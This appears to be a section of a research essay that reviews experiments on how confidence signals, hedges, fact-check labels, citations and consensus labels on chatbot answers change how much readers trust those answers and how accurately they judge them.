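For example, a reader might ask a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions and get 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The reader accepts 80% of the answers and chooses the opposite for the rest. The developer then puts "This answer may be wrong" under every answer, and the reader accepts only 60%. The last column shows a warning that appears mostly on wrong answers.

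| | No warning | Warning on every answer | Warning mostly on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 50 | 40 | 30 | 38 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 50 | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 50 | 50 | 73 |

The warning on every answer prevents ten errors and causes ten others. A developer who counted only the wrong answers that people accepted would see the count fall from 40 to 30 and call the warning a success. If the chatbot had been right 70 times out of 100, the same warning would have reduced correct decisions from 62 to 54.

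*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study that compared several interventions. They reduced people's overreliance on a language model's advice but did not make their reliance more appropriate. In another study it cites, confidence scores calibrated people's trust without improving their decisions, and people could not tell which answers were wrong among those with similar scores.

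### How much of a model's doubt reaches the reader

A chatbot's ordinary answers give readers little of the information about correctness that is in the model's own probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' usual explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

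The researchers then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose and fell with the wording. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

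Hedges should help more when readers can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people difficult medical questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI search engine that linked to sources. Participants who saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than those who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

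The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate an error. The improvement seems to have come from participants accepting fewer wrong answers. Unlike the reader in the table, the participants could consult sources.

A larger and more recent experiment found only small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the snake plant every day. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons plus a sentence such as "Plant experts agree", or no addition.

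Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence signal averaged 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively, so a high-confidence signal raised an answer's rating about as much as being right did. The signal had this effect on both right and wrong answers. Even answers with a low-confidence signal were rated well above the middle of the scale.

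These signals were unrelated to whether the answer was right, so the experiment shows how far a signal can move belief but not how well a calibrated one would work. Participants also saw only one answer each and had no chance to learn whether the signals were reliable. Once participants saw the correct answer, the type of signal no longer affected trust, but they lost more trust when a wrong answer had come with high confidence.

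Warren and colleagues suggest that developers might prefer cautious signals for this reason. Understating confidence would also be a mistake for a system that tracks claims, because readers would start to doubt well-established ones.

### When the checker is wrong

Fact-checking labels state a verdict instead of a degree of confidence, and people follow them even when the verdict is wrong. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true and four false, and gave an uncertain answer for the other 13.

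The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. Fact-checks written by people raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance, but they did clear harm in two cases. Belief fell by 13 points for true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false, and it rose by 9 points for false headlines on which its verdict was uncertain.

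Newer checkers are much more accurate. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans discuss headlines with chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. The chatbots correctly labeled at least 80% of the true headlines and 85% of the false ones. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, before and after the conversation. The researchers assigned the chatbots in the first study, and participants chose one in the second.

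| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. A chatbot that always answers "true" or "false" therefore has to be right about half the time before it raises average trust in true headlines. This probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments, since ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed only 15% of the true headlines. But even with an accurate checker, a reader who gets a wrong verdict is worse off than with no checker.

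Distrusting the chatbot did little to stop it from swaying participants. The researchers gave one chatbot a left-wing slant and sources, and the other a right-wing slant and sources. Most participants noticed the slant, but their trust still moved toward the chatbot's verdict, even when its politics differed from their own.

The results for "unverifiable" matter most for a record that includes conjectures. Average trust fell in three of the four cases, as if the label were a milder form of "false". But in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, an "unsure" verdict made people more likely to believe false headlines. Readers can't tell from either word whether the checker missed existing evidence or nobody has any. A record could make this clear by using two labels, such as "we found no evidence" and "specialists consider this an open question".

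### Why claims without a flag gain credibility

Flags also affect how readers judge the unflagged claims around them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people rate the headlines without warnings as more accurate. Readers seem to assume that a headline without a warning has passed a check. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that this inference is "perfectly rational", because readers can't tell whether anyone has checked a story without a warning.

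When a checker has flagged some false claims, readers are right to trust the unflagged ones a little more. If 20 of 100 claims are false and a checker examines half of the 100 at random, flagging every false one it finds, it will flag about ten. About ten of the remaining 90 are false, so an unflagged claim is now about 89% likely to be true, up from 80%.

The size of the increase depends on how many claims the checker examined. If it examined only a tenth of them, a claim without a flag is 82% likely to be true, but a reader who assumes the checker examined everything will treat that claim as certain. The more false claims the checker leaves unexamined, the more of them this reader will believe.

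The problem applies to any tool that marks only faults, including Forethought's proposed highlighting of weak passages. Rand's solution of putting "Verified" tags on stories that turn out to be true eliminated the effect. Readers then know that a story without a tag is unchecked. A record of claims could go further and label those claims "not checked". But a checker has to be good at confirming true claims before it can use a "verified" label widely. ChatGPT 3.5 was good at finding false headlines, but it could have put that label on only three of the 20 true ones.

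### Words, numbers, colors and links

People disagree widely about what words for probability mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools older studies and finds that, on average, people take "very likely" to mean 85%, "quite likely" 72% and "somewhat likely" 59%. In one of those studies, the middle half of people's interpretations of "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. People use "possible" even more loosely, for probabilities from 17% to 89%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025).

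Readers can misread a probability term if they have never seen its official definition. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%, but the average reader would take the phrase to mean a lower probability.

AI systems that read a record would also introduce distortions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they believed the statement it described. People do this too, but much less. If a record stored only "probably", a chatbot that already believed the claim might pass it on as nearly certain. Storing a numerical probability as well would make this mistake easier to catch.

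Numbers are more precise, but readers may not know what they measure. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about scores such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

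These readings can lead to very different decisions. If an answer contains five independent claims, each with an 85% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 44%. A reader who takes 85% as the probability for the whole answer will be overconfident. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score means and what evidence it comes from. A label such as "85% likely to be true, based on three trials" would do both.

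Color can show which part of an answer is doubtful, but it doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions each, along with a language model's answers, four of them right and four wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a single score for the answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on each word, darker where the model's confidence was lower.

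The shading made people agree with the model more often, both when it was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). These changes offset each other, so accuracy stayed at about 65%. The first table shows the opposite pattern, with people trusting both right and wrong answers less.

The diagram reduced how often people checked the model's answers but did not change how often they agreed with it. They clicked links about 43% less than the group without scores and searched the web about 28% less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have helped participants judge the answer without outside sources, but participants' accuracy did not improve.

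Each format calculated its scores differently, so the experiment can't separate the effect of color from the effect of the scores. The shading was based on token probabilities, which are a poor guide to whether a claim is true, so better scores might have led to better decisions.

Flagging every sentence helps readers decide what to check only if the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) calculates that a system with typical scores would have to discard more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

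The same arithmetic applies to a system that flags doubtful claims instead of discarding them. Of 100 claims, 75 are true. To make the unflagged claims 95% reliable, the system can leave only about 37 true claims and two false ones unflagged. It flags the other 38 true claims and 23 false ones, so more than 60% of its flags are on true claims. Readers who check a few flags and find nothing wrong may stop checking. Letting readers set the threshold, as participants could with the red shading, would help those with time to check only the most doubtful claims.

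Links to sources let readers check a claim, but they also make an answer look more reliable to people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people rated chatbot answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without. But how often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its answers and was right 85% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 85% of its answers and was right 94% of the time.

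Few people open the sources that AI answers cite. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students were generally satisfied with the answers but clicked on references at most about 12% of the time.

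People may overestimate how much they check. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. Both figures can be accurate, since someone who checks one answer in a hundred does so "some of the time", and many Google searches need no checking.

Sources seem to help when people have a reason to use them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model. Adding links to sources made participants rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which is the effect a good flag should have. Adding an explanation instead made them rely more on both. Paid participants facing hard questions probably check sources more often than people doing ordinary searches, so the benefit may be smaller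 in daily use.

A system can reduce the work by showing the relevant passage next to the claim, as Forethought proposes. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred this to a bare link, because they could see exactly what the answer had taken from the source.

### Should labels follow consensus?

Readers who open a source may still be unable to judge it, so many labels depend on what specialists accept. Supporters of such labels can cite a study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which participants did worse than the model when they overruled it on subjects they didn't know. For most readers, the view of specialists who have weighed all the evidence is a better guide than their own impression of one paper. Without a label, a travel site's claim that stockings save lives can look as credible as a medical review.

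One objection to labels based on consensus is that they treat a correct minority view the same way as a mistake. Experiments on headlines suggest that readers would follow such a label even when it is wrong. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites research in which malicious labels made authentic content less credible. A study by He and colleagues found that trust in true headlines fell by about one point out of five when a chatbot called them false. These studies involved news, not scientific disputes, so the effect on minority views in science could be larger or smaller.

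Labels could also make a mistaken consensus last longer. If journal editors and funders used them to decide which ideas deserved attention, fewer researchers would test the minority view. The lack of new evidence for it would then look like a reason to keep the label. He and colleagues also raise a concern about power, because only a few companies control the models that would label claims for millions of people.

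How useful the label "rejected" is depends on how often the minority is right and on what people use the label for. Suppose most specialists reject 100 medical claims, five of which are true. The label helps a patient who has to choose a treatment today, because the patient is usually better off avoiding all 100. A researcher looking for something to test may care most about finding the five, and the label doesn't help with that because all 100 claims carry it.

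Much of the conflict disappears if the label describes what specialists believe without declaring the claim true or false. "Most specialists reject this claim, as of December 2026" can be accurate even if the claim is true. Before the autumn of 2026, a record could have accurately described the claim that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 as "unproved, but many researchers expect it", and nobody would have had to retract that description when the proof of 9/4 appeared. Labeling the claim "established" would have misled readers and discouraged anyone who suspected a higher value.

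Another remedy is to show the reasons for the label and the main objections to it. He and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed a label more when they were given details about the fact-check or about how the label was produced. This is an improvement only when the label is right. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on wrong answers too.

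Showing readers objections to an answer may protect them from errors better than showing them reasons for it. In the same experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that readers respond to visible conflicts in the evidence. This result is weak support for showing dissent, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none presented a real scientific dispute.

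Researchers could test whether fuller labels help readers judge minority claims by using old claims whose outcomes are now known. Some readers would see only "Most specialists reject this", and others would also see the reasons and the strongest objection. If the fuller label works, it should reduce trust less in the claims that later proved correct than in those that did not. Participants would have to be unfamiliar with the outcomes, so obscure claims would work best.

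Showing dissent for every claim would create the opposite problem. If a flat-earth argument appeared next to the measurements of the Earth's shape, readers might think scientists were divided. A record therefore has to show how much evidence each side has, counting copied reports only once, and whether anyone has answered the objection. For the probiotics in the travel article, one line would be enough: "Contested: in five trials with 897 children, diarrhea was 0.6 days shorter on average, but the results differed widely."
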